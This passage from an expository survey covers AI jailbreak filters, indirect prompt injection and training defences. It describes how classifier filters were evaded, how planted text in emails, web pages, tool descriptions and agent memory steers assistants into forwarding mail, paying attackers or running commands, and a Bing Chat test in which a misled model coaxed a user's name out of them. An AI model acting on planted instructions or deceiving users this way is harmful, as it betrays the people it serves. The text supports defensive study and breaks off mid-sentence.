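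Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype of the company's filters withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works for many different forbidden requests. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, and participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, discovered one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic.

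The testers used a stricter definition of success than Wei and colleagues had. In the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model grades each answer against a list of the topics that a thorough answer would cover. The answer counts as a jailbreak only if it covers enough of them, which excludes vague or evasive replies.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaws in this design and how Anthropic rebuilt it. Some attackers split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through harmless-looking text, such as computer code, for the model to reassemble. The input filter did not flag the fragments. Others got the model to answer in riddles or code words, so the output filter, which had no access to the question, classified the answer as harmless. Government testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had also found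 universal jailbreaks in several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which led Anthropic to change the architecture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of their joint work.

These tricks made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only 32.3 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, who thought the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could devise a third that weakened the model less.

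The researchers first replaced the input filter with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt that produced it. Disguised requests and replies are much easier to recognise when the two are read together. The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. False alarms from the lighter classifier were acceptable because they led to a second check rather than a refusal.

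Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which does its work with numbers that the protected model has already computed. If ψₜ is the model's internal representation at token t, the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. That is one weighted sum per token, thousands of times less work than running even a small language model. Training it is awkward, however, because the labels apply to whole conversations while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm, and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was surest of harm. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then counted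 for very little.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone.

Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if graders scored its answers to more than five of the questions as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

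| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest version clearly needs less computing power than the last generation. If the last generation needed about as much as the filters of early 2025, the newest version adds less than one per cent to the computing power needed to run the model.

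Cunningham and colleagues contrast their filters' refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, with the original filters' 0.38 per cent. But the last-generation filters in their own comparison refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Most of the improvement on 0.38 per cent must have come from something other than the new design.

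The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover and did not get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four on average, though chance alone would have produced one or none about one time in nine. The versions also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

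A bounty programme can miss a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the programme found one for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using considerable effort and automated tools. The filters also cover only the subjects in their constitution, and Vassilev's proof about finite sets of guardrails implies that adding more would not make them complete.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. For higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause a reply while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. Another filter scans all conversations and picks out those about biology or cybersecurity, which a slower filter then assesses. OpenAI may also restrict or ban accounts that keep probing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI told users to expect these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security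 work, more often than it ultimately intended.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden information roughly as accurate as an unguarded model's answers. The table combines figures from its trends report and from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, with a 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that The Decoder reported.

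| System and subject | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months afterwards, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

These numbers may mean that attacks have become much harder. The time testers needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose about fortyfold in six months. They broke the earlier system with a publicly known jailbreak but had to invent a new one for the later system, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Its testers have also had help that a criminal would lack. When they examined the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave them its internal policies, versions of the model with some guardrails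 removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models.

The rise is uneven, though. The comparison covers only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and which products it chose to protect. Also, only the first attacker has to spend an expert's hours finding a jailbreak. After someone publishes it, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

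By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it kept finding them in 2026. Its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones.

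*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks four leading models by the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and it estimated that breaking either would cost at least $14,000. FAR.AI did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

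The two findings on GPT-5.6 are compatible, because the testers searched in different ways. According to the full paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts. Where none of them worked, it reported a statistical lower bound on the cost. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, so this kind of search should need more than 330 attempts for each success. The bound applies to attackers who shuffle known techniques, and gives little indication of what a specialist could achieve by spending a day inventing a new one.

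Claude Fable 5 had already failed once outside a test. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the reason was a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, by which time it had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI's favourable result appeared four weeks after access resumed.

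The results for GPT-6 Astra are the strongest that OpenAI has published. Four private red-teaming companies, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users get, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, meaning one that unlocks forbidden behaviour without ruining the model's performance. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added defences against them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. Its stated aim is to make them slow and costly to find, and it keeps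 a team ready to respond when someone finds one.

That approach depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and the company cannot fix a jailbreak in copies other people hold. Davies estimated that these open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute therefore values strong safeguards on leading models mainly for the time they provide before the same abilities become widely available. That time may be short in cybersecurity, where the institute's 2026 tests found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released only four to seven months earlier.

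## Instructions planted in what a model reads

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page, an email or some other resource and waits for another person's system to read it. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C, and most early work assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by third parties.

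### From a planted sentence to an action

Suppose the email assistant can forward messages as well as summarise them. A stranger who wants to read the user's private mail could attack it in five steps.

1. The stranger sends the user an email containing a passage meant for the assistant, which asks it to forward certain other messages to an outside address.
2. The user asks for a summary of the newest message, and the software fetches the stranger's email as it would any other.
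3. The software adds the email to the context, after the system prompt and the user's request.
4. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. If the planted passage has enough influence, that output is a call to the forwarding tool.
5. The software carries out the call, using the user's own access to the mailbox.

The attacker doesn't need a password to get the mail forwarded. The software forwards it because the model issued the request, and has no record of which words in the context led to that request.

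Greshake and colleagues also describe routes other than email. Attackers can plant text on websites and use search engine tricks to push those sites up the rankings, or put it in the comments of shared code. They can also get the user to deliver the text, for example by adding a passage to whatever the user copies from a web page and pastes into a chatbot. The planted text can be short and send the model to another page that holds the full instructions.

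The researchers tested these ideas on applications they had built themselves, mostly with GPT-4, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Their own applications had tools for searching, reading and sending email, and storing notes, but the tools returned prepared content and couldn't reach real systems. To test Bing Chat, they hid instructions in the code of web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in Microsoft's browser, where the chatbot could read them.

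Bing Chat followed hidden instructions. At the time, it ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. In most tests, the planted text affected replies for the rest of the conversation. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, were less reliable and were much less effective in larger programs.

### The comparison with SQL injection

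Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. A staff directory, for example, might take the surname a visitor types and insert it into a command:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

This works until somebody looks up O'Brien:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

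The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. Those letters mean nothing in SQL, so it reports an error. An attacker would type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, which might make the database return or delete every record.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it, and the program sends the surname separately:

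`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it considers the name. O'Brien is then seven characters to compare with the surnames on file, and so is anything else a visitor types, however much it looks like SQL. If q is the programmer's command and v is the visitor's input, the database computes

$$\text{result} = \text{run}(\text{parse}(q),\, v)$$

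Because parse(q) does not depend on v, no input can change what the command does.

A developer could write a prompt in the same style, with a request to summarise an email and a gap for the email itself. But filling the gap produces a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes

$$p(y \mid q \oplus v)$$

which is the probability of each possible output y given the developer's words q joined to the sender's words v. The email can therefore affect the probability of every output, including a call to the forwarding tool. It has to have some influence, because a summary that did not depend on the email would be useless.

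The special tokens that label the parts of a model's context are the closest equivalent to the question mark placeholder in an SQL command. Software can stop a sender from forging those tokens, much as a program can escape an apostrophe. But no parser limits how much the ordinary words between the tokens influence the model.

NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy that many weaknesses of language systems come from supplying data and instructions through the same channel, and calls this "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was once more comfortable with it. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre said two years earlier that prompt injection might prove to be the "SQL injection of the future".

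The two positions are compatible, since NIST describes what causes prompt injection and David C is mainly concerned with how to fix it. NIST's comparison helps developers find the vulnerable places, which are wherever a program joins its own instructions to untrusted text. David C worries that people who have fixed SQL injection will expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

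David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. The email assistant fits because it can read the mailbox and the stranger cannot. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do. The argument concerns current models, and David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

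SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults became normal. David C fears that companies are now doing the same with generative AI, building it into their products before adding protection.

### Attacks without an obvious command

David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Anyone who saw the sentence would recognise it as an attack. An applicant could also write, falsely, that the company had already interviewed and approved them. That sentence contains no command, but it might have the same effect on the system's score.

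False context of this kind has already appeared on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Zscaler discovered a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site hid instructions for AI agents to treat it as the "authoritative" DeBank and rank it first. Zscaler tested 26 models on the site, and two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate. Neither made this mistake when Zscaler also gave it the real site for comparison, so the false claim seems to have worked mainly when the model had nothing to check it against.

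Attackers can also present their goal as a step that the user's task requires. Zscaler found a fake software documentation page with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly required to fix an error. The payment went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. An agent trying to fix the error would have had no reason to see the purchase as a departure from its task, because real software often needs a paid key.

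An attacker can also redefine a term in the user's instruction. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay invoices from approved suppliers, and a company writes on its invoice that the approved list now includes it. The assistant could then pay the wrong company while still following the wording of the user's instruction.

Defenders cannot avoid the problem by removing every instruction from outside material, because users often want the assistant to follow some of those instructions. The same sentence can also be an instruction in one task and not in another.

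| Sentence in the material | Task that makes it information | Task that makes it an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Please reply by Friday | Summarise this email | Answer my routine mail |
| Install the latest version first | Correct the spelling in this manual | Set up the program by following this manual |
| Applicants must attach two references | Translate this job advertisement | Prepare my application for this job |

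Even openly hostile phrases are ambiguous out of context. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched web pages and server responses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They found 31,206 matches but, after checking them, judged that only 15,387, about half, functioned as instructions to an AI system. The rest included tutorials, news articles and documentation about prompt injection.

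Khodayari and colleagues searched for listed override phrases, so they could not find attacks that used none of them. They report that 99 per cent of the planted prompts tried to override the model's task directly, but their search was bound to produce a figure like that. The figure gives little idea of how often attackers use false context or invented prerequisites.

### What agents add

An agent can act on planted text before anyone reads its output. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale demonstrated this risk in an experiment with agents that handle money. Nine of the ten leading models they tested bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The experiment did not take money from real customers.

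Because an agent runs in a loop, one planted passage can also lead it to fetch more instructions. Greshake and colleagues built an application in which a misled model contacted a mock attacker's server for new instructions. If the model repeated this at each of the user's requests, the attacker could keep changing the model's instructions without planting anything new in the user's mail or on a website.

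Many agents save notes for later sessions, which lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In another test, Greshake and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple note store and exposed it to planted text containing an instruction to save part of the attack there. They then reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation. Reading them put the attacker's text back into the context, and the model followed it again. The planted instructions only made the model talk like a pirate, but a real attacker could store more harmful ones. Deleting the original email or web page would not remove the copy in the notes.

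Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions. A model learns which tools it can use from text in its context, such as its system prompt. If an outside company supplies a tool, that company may also write its description. A hostile supplier could include an instruction that the model would read at the start of every session, even if it never used the tool. The user may see only the tool's name and an icon.

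Agents can also pass an attack on to one another. In Greshake and colleagues' email application, a planted message led the model to look up the user's contacts and send the message to them. Any contact whose assistant read incoming mail could then spread it further. Whether such a worm grows depends on a simple product:

$$R = c \times p$$

Here c is the average number of new people each affected assistant writes to, and p is the share of those people whose assistants follow the message and pass it on. The number of affected assistants grows at first if R is above 1. With 200 contacts each, a share of only 1 per cent gives R = 2, so each affected assistant leads on average to two more. A widely used assistant could therefore spread a worm even if it resisted nearly every copy. However, a spam filter that recognised the message could quickly reduce p, and the researchers demonstrated the worm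 only on mock accounts.

Some attacks on agents exploit ordinary programming errors rather than planted text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found such an error in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting certain built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Checking that the click is genuine should fix this flaw. Planted text is harder to defend against because the agent has a legitimate reason to read it.

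### Why the user sees nothing wrong

NIST points out that the victim of indirect prompt injection is often the user. The user may have made an ordinary request and has little chance of noticing the attack, partly because people and models see different versions of the same page.

A browser does not show a web page's comments, its descriptive data for search engines or text positioned off the screen. A program that passes the page to a model may include all of these. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the planted prompts they confirmed were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so a user could not have found them by reading the page carefully. Attackers often made the visible prompts hard to notice, for example by using tiny type or text with little contrast against the background.

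The output can look normal too. An attacker may want the assistant to complete the user's task, because a missing summary would attract attention. The user then receives an accurate summary while the assistant forwards mail in the background.

A misled model can send out private data by requesting a web address that contains the data, because the site's owner receives the full address, including any words added to the end. NIST also lists attacks that use images for this purpose. The model's reply includes a link to a picture on the attacker's site, with the data in the link's address. The chat program requests the picture to display it, which sends the data without the user clicking on anything.

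Sometimes the attacker needs the user's help, and the model can persuade the user to give it. In one test on Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues planted an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's plans, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had the name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address and urged the user to follow it. The planted text specified the goal but did not script the conversation, which the model adapted to the user's answers.

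### Planted text on the open web

Experiments like these show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often anyone tries. To find out, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in October 2025. They confirmed planted prompts on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 11,722 pages.

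In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted about 81 per cent of the prompts on their own sites, so most did not come from criminals who had broken in. Another 18 per cent were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and about 2 per cent were in comments and similar user contributions.

Around 4,000 of the planted prompts in the full collection were meant to protect content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, which would spoil the work of a program copying the site. A publisher may see such text as self-defence against AI companies copying its articles, but it is still misdirection for the person whose assistant reads the page.

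These prompts seldom worked. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, even the most susceptible model complied in at most about 8 per cent of trials. Since 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the cases, many of the people who planted the prompts had apparently copied a well-known phrase without testing it.

Large companies have planted instructions too. In December 2026 the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had used the prompts to combat abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts came from a service the agents were using, so a rule to trust only established companies would not have blocked them.

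The two sites that Zscaler found are closer to ordinary crime. Their owners had manipulated search engines to attract agents, and the site that sold fake licence keys also tried to cheat human programmers. Zscaler discovered the sites in the wild, but the evidence that they could work comes from its own controlled tests, in which 4 of the 26 models made the payment. Mascellino's report of the research mentions no real user whose agent paid. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

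### The unauthorised Cline release

The best documented case with real consequences involves Cline, an open-source AI tool for programmers. Its developers keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025 they added an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and gave each new issue a first response. The agent could run commands on the computer that hosted it, and the software put each issue's title straight into its prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore put instructions in the prompt by writing them in a title.

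The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), published under the name adnanthekhan, Khan describes testing it on a copy of the project. Khan worded the test title like an error message, writing that the agent needed to install a helper program before it could continue and should then carry on with its normal work. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline was using, installed the program in every attempt.

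The agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared temporary storage with an automated job that published new versions every night. An attacker who controlled the agent's computer could leave altered files in that storage and, once the nightly job loaded them, steal the job's publishing credentials. Khan reported this privately and spent more than five weeks trying to get a response.

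| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong publishing credential |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that stolen credentials still work |
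| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all of them |
| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version, which stays up for about eight hours |

The unauthorised release was a version of Cline's command-line program, which users download from npm, a public registry of software packages. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the program was otherwise identical to the previous release, that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody received malicious code. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists the release as malicious code. The two accounts differ mainly over whether to use the word "malicious". Both agree that someone published the release without permission, and Cline says that it had not authorised the installation of OpenClaw.

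Some retellings are more definite than the evidence allows. The security vendor Grith titled a post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but the post's text shows that the figure of about 4,000 is the number of downloads. One person or automated system can download a package several times, so fewer computers may have been affected.

How the intruder first got in is also uncertain. Khan found traces in the nightly jobs that matched a tool Khan had published, and called the issue-answering agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more firmly that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attack through an issue title could have worked, but does not identify the issue that started this attack. Planted text is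 therefore the likely but unproven cause of the theft.

The damage could have been far worse, because the credentials at risk included those for Cline's extensions for code editors. According to Khan, Cline had celebrated five million installations, and many editors install updates automatically. An attacker who published a hostile extension could have reached passwords and private code on many computers. Cline's review found no unauthorised versions of the extensions and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

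Cline removed the agent rather than trying to teach it to recognise hostile titles, and said that any replacement would be able to read but not run commands. It also stopped using shared temporary storage in publishing jobs and replaced its permanent npm credentials with temporary ones tied to a particular automated job. The company now tests whether old credentials have stopped working, because in February it relied on a management page that did not show the one still active. Cline concluded in its post-mortem that letting a model run commands while it reads text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to run commands on the machine.

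## Teaching models to ignore planted instructions, and screening for them

Cline dealt with planted instructions by removing the agent that read them. Developers who want to keep their agents have tried to make the model ignore planted instructions, or to detect them before the model acts on them. Nearly all of these methods depend on the software correctly identifying which text comes from outside. An email assistant can do this because its own code fetched the message, but a chatbot usually can't distinguish a paragraph the user wrote from one the user copied from a website.

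### Marking the text and repeating the request

The defences that need the fewest resources change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to alter a document so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, such as a caret, so that the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document to Base64 or a similar code. In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. The model then does its usual task, such as summarising the document.

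The Microsoft researchers tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations on one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When summarising the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with the keyword more than half the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about a document, the rate was 8 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding.

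Datamarking did not measurably lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding needs a model that reads Base64 fluently. GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes on encoded text, though GPT-4 handled it adequately. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer chose can write the closing delimiter into the document. With datamarking, the developer can pick a character that ordinary text never contains and delete it from incoming documents before marking them.

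Google's engineers tested a similar defence on Gemini, inserting marks every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the marks helped more by making the planted words harder to recognise as an instruction than by showing the model where the text came from. The engineers expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

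Another prompt-only defence repeats the user's request after the outside text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-7B, a small open-weight model, against an attack that plants a fake reply to make the user's task look finished and then adds a new instruction. The attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time with no defence, 83 per cent with a warning before the outside text, and 39 per cent with the request repeated after it.

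The benefit varies between models. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that repetition cut the success rate of the best handwritten attack from 75 to 38 per cent on Llama-7B, but that the rate rose slightly on the newer Llama 3 8B, from 51 to 55 per cent.

In an agent, the software repeats the task description after every tool result. As *RAISED* (2026) notes, this needs no training and no second model, but it lengthens the context at every step. A 300-word description repeated after 40 tool results adds 12,000 words.

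### Ranking instructions by their source

Prompt-only defences use instructions to try to get a model to treat some text differently, without training it to do so. OpenAI began training models for this with the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The hierarchy gave system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool results.

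A model that ignored everything below the top level would be useless, so the researchers trained it on both compatible and incompatible lower-level instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. They produced many of these examples with an automated attacker that planted instructions in search results, and treated every instruction in a search result as one to ignore.

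Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to attacks that try to extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no examples of them. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be every possible response, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the system message to the tools. Then

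$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with the instructions it is already following from higher-ranked sources. Suppose a developer limits summaries to 50 words, a user asks for one entirely in Spanish, and an email contains an instruction to write only in French. The model can follow the first two instructions together, so it should. It should ignore the third because a summary entirely in Spanish can't also be in French.

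This rule settles conflicts, but a planted instruction may not conflict with any other instruction. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email says to forward it, an assistant can do both. Read literally, the rule permits the forwarding unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by having the model treat unrelated instructions as conflicting and ignore all instructions from tools. That is safer, but it would also stop an assistant from following a software manual when the user wants it to.

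Guo and colleagues trained the ranking with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. They kept the tasks easy, such as including a certain word, so that failures would come from conflicting instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. A second model wrote a conflicting low-priority message, tried it on the model in training and revised it, up to a fixed limit. Short programs marked the results, because a model judge might have rewarded responses that only looked right. In some tasks a refusal counted as a failure.

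GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The model resolved conflicts between system and user messages far better than before, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 per cent. In a comparison of ordinary chat answers, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

Models seem to learn the specific priority rankings they were trained on better than the general idea of ranking instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between instructions with many levels of priority. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 per cent right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI had reported more than 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The paper estimates that at least 80 per cent is attainable on its benchmark.

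### Reserved separators

StruQ comes closer to the parameterised query that protects databases. The developer's program passes the prompt and the data separately to ordinary code, which joins them with tokens reserved for that purpose. The code also deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forgery can create another, just as deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

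A separator has no effect until a model learns what it means. Starting from a model with no training in following instructions, the researchers fine-tuned it on a public set of tasks, each with a prompt, some data and a good answer. They left half of the examples alone. In a quarter they added an instruction from another example to the data, and in the last quarter they put a fake reply and imitation separators in front of the added instruction. Examples without a data part stayed unchanged. The target was always the answer to the original prompt, so training minimised

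$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where x is the input, including any planted instruction, and y_w is the wanted answer. The loss is small when the model makes that answer likely. Because the planted instructions came from the same collection as the real ones, the model couldn't tell them apart by subject or style and had to rely on their position.

On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2 per cent or less. The quality of ordinary answers held steady on Llama and fell by about one percentage point on Mistral. Automated attacks that searched for effective wording succeeded more often. One used another language model to write the planted text, and succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the defended Llama and 36 per cent against the defended Mistral. Another used the model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters,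 and succeeded more than half the time.

StruQ suits programs that call a model with a fixed task and a separate document. Chen and colleagues doubt that chatbot users would be willing to label each part of what they type.

### Training on pairs of answers

Sizhe Chen was first author of *StruQ*, SecAlign and two successors to SecAlign. SecAlign addresses a gap in StruQ's loss, which rewards the wanted answer but has no term for the unwanted one. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible outputs of length L, so training can make the wanted answer more likely while hardly changing the chance that the model obeys the attacker. A classifier with two labels doesn't have this problem, because raising the probability of one lowers the other.

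SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. Suppose one example asks for a summary of an email about a meeting, and another asks for the capital of Peru. The researchers put the second question inside the email. The wanted answer y_w is the summary, and the unwanted answer y_l is "Lima". Both already exist in the dataset, so nobody has to write or rate anything. Training then minimises a loss from a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

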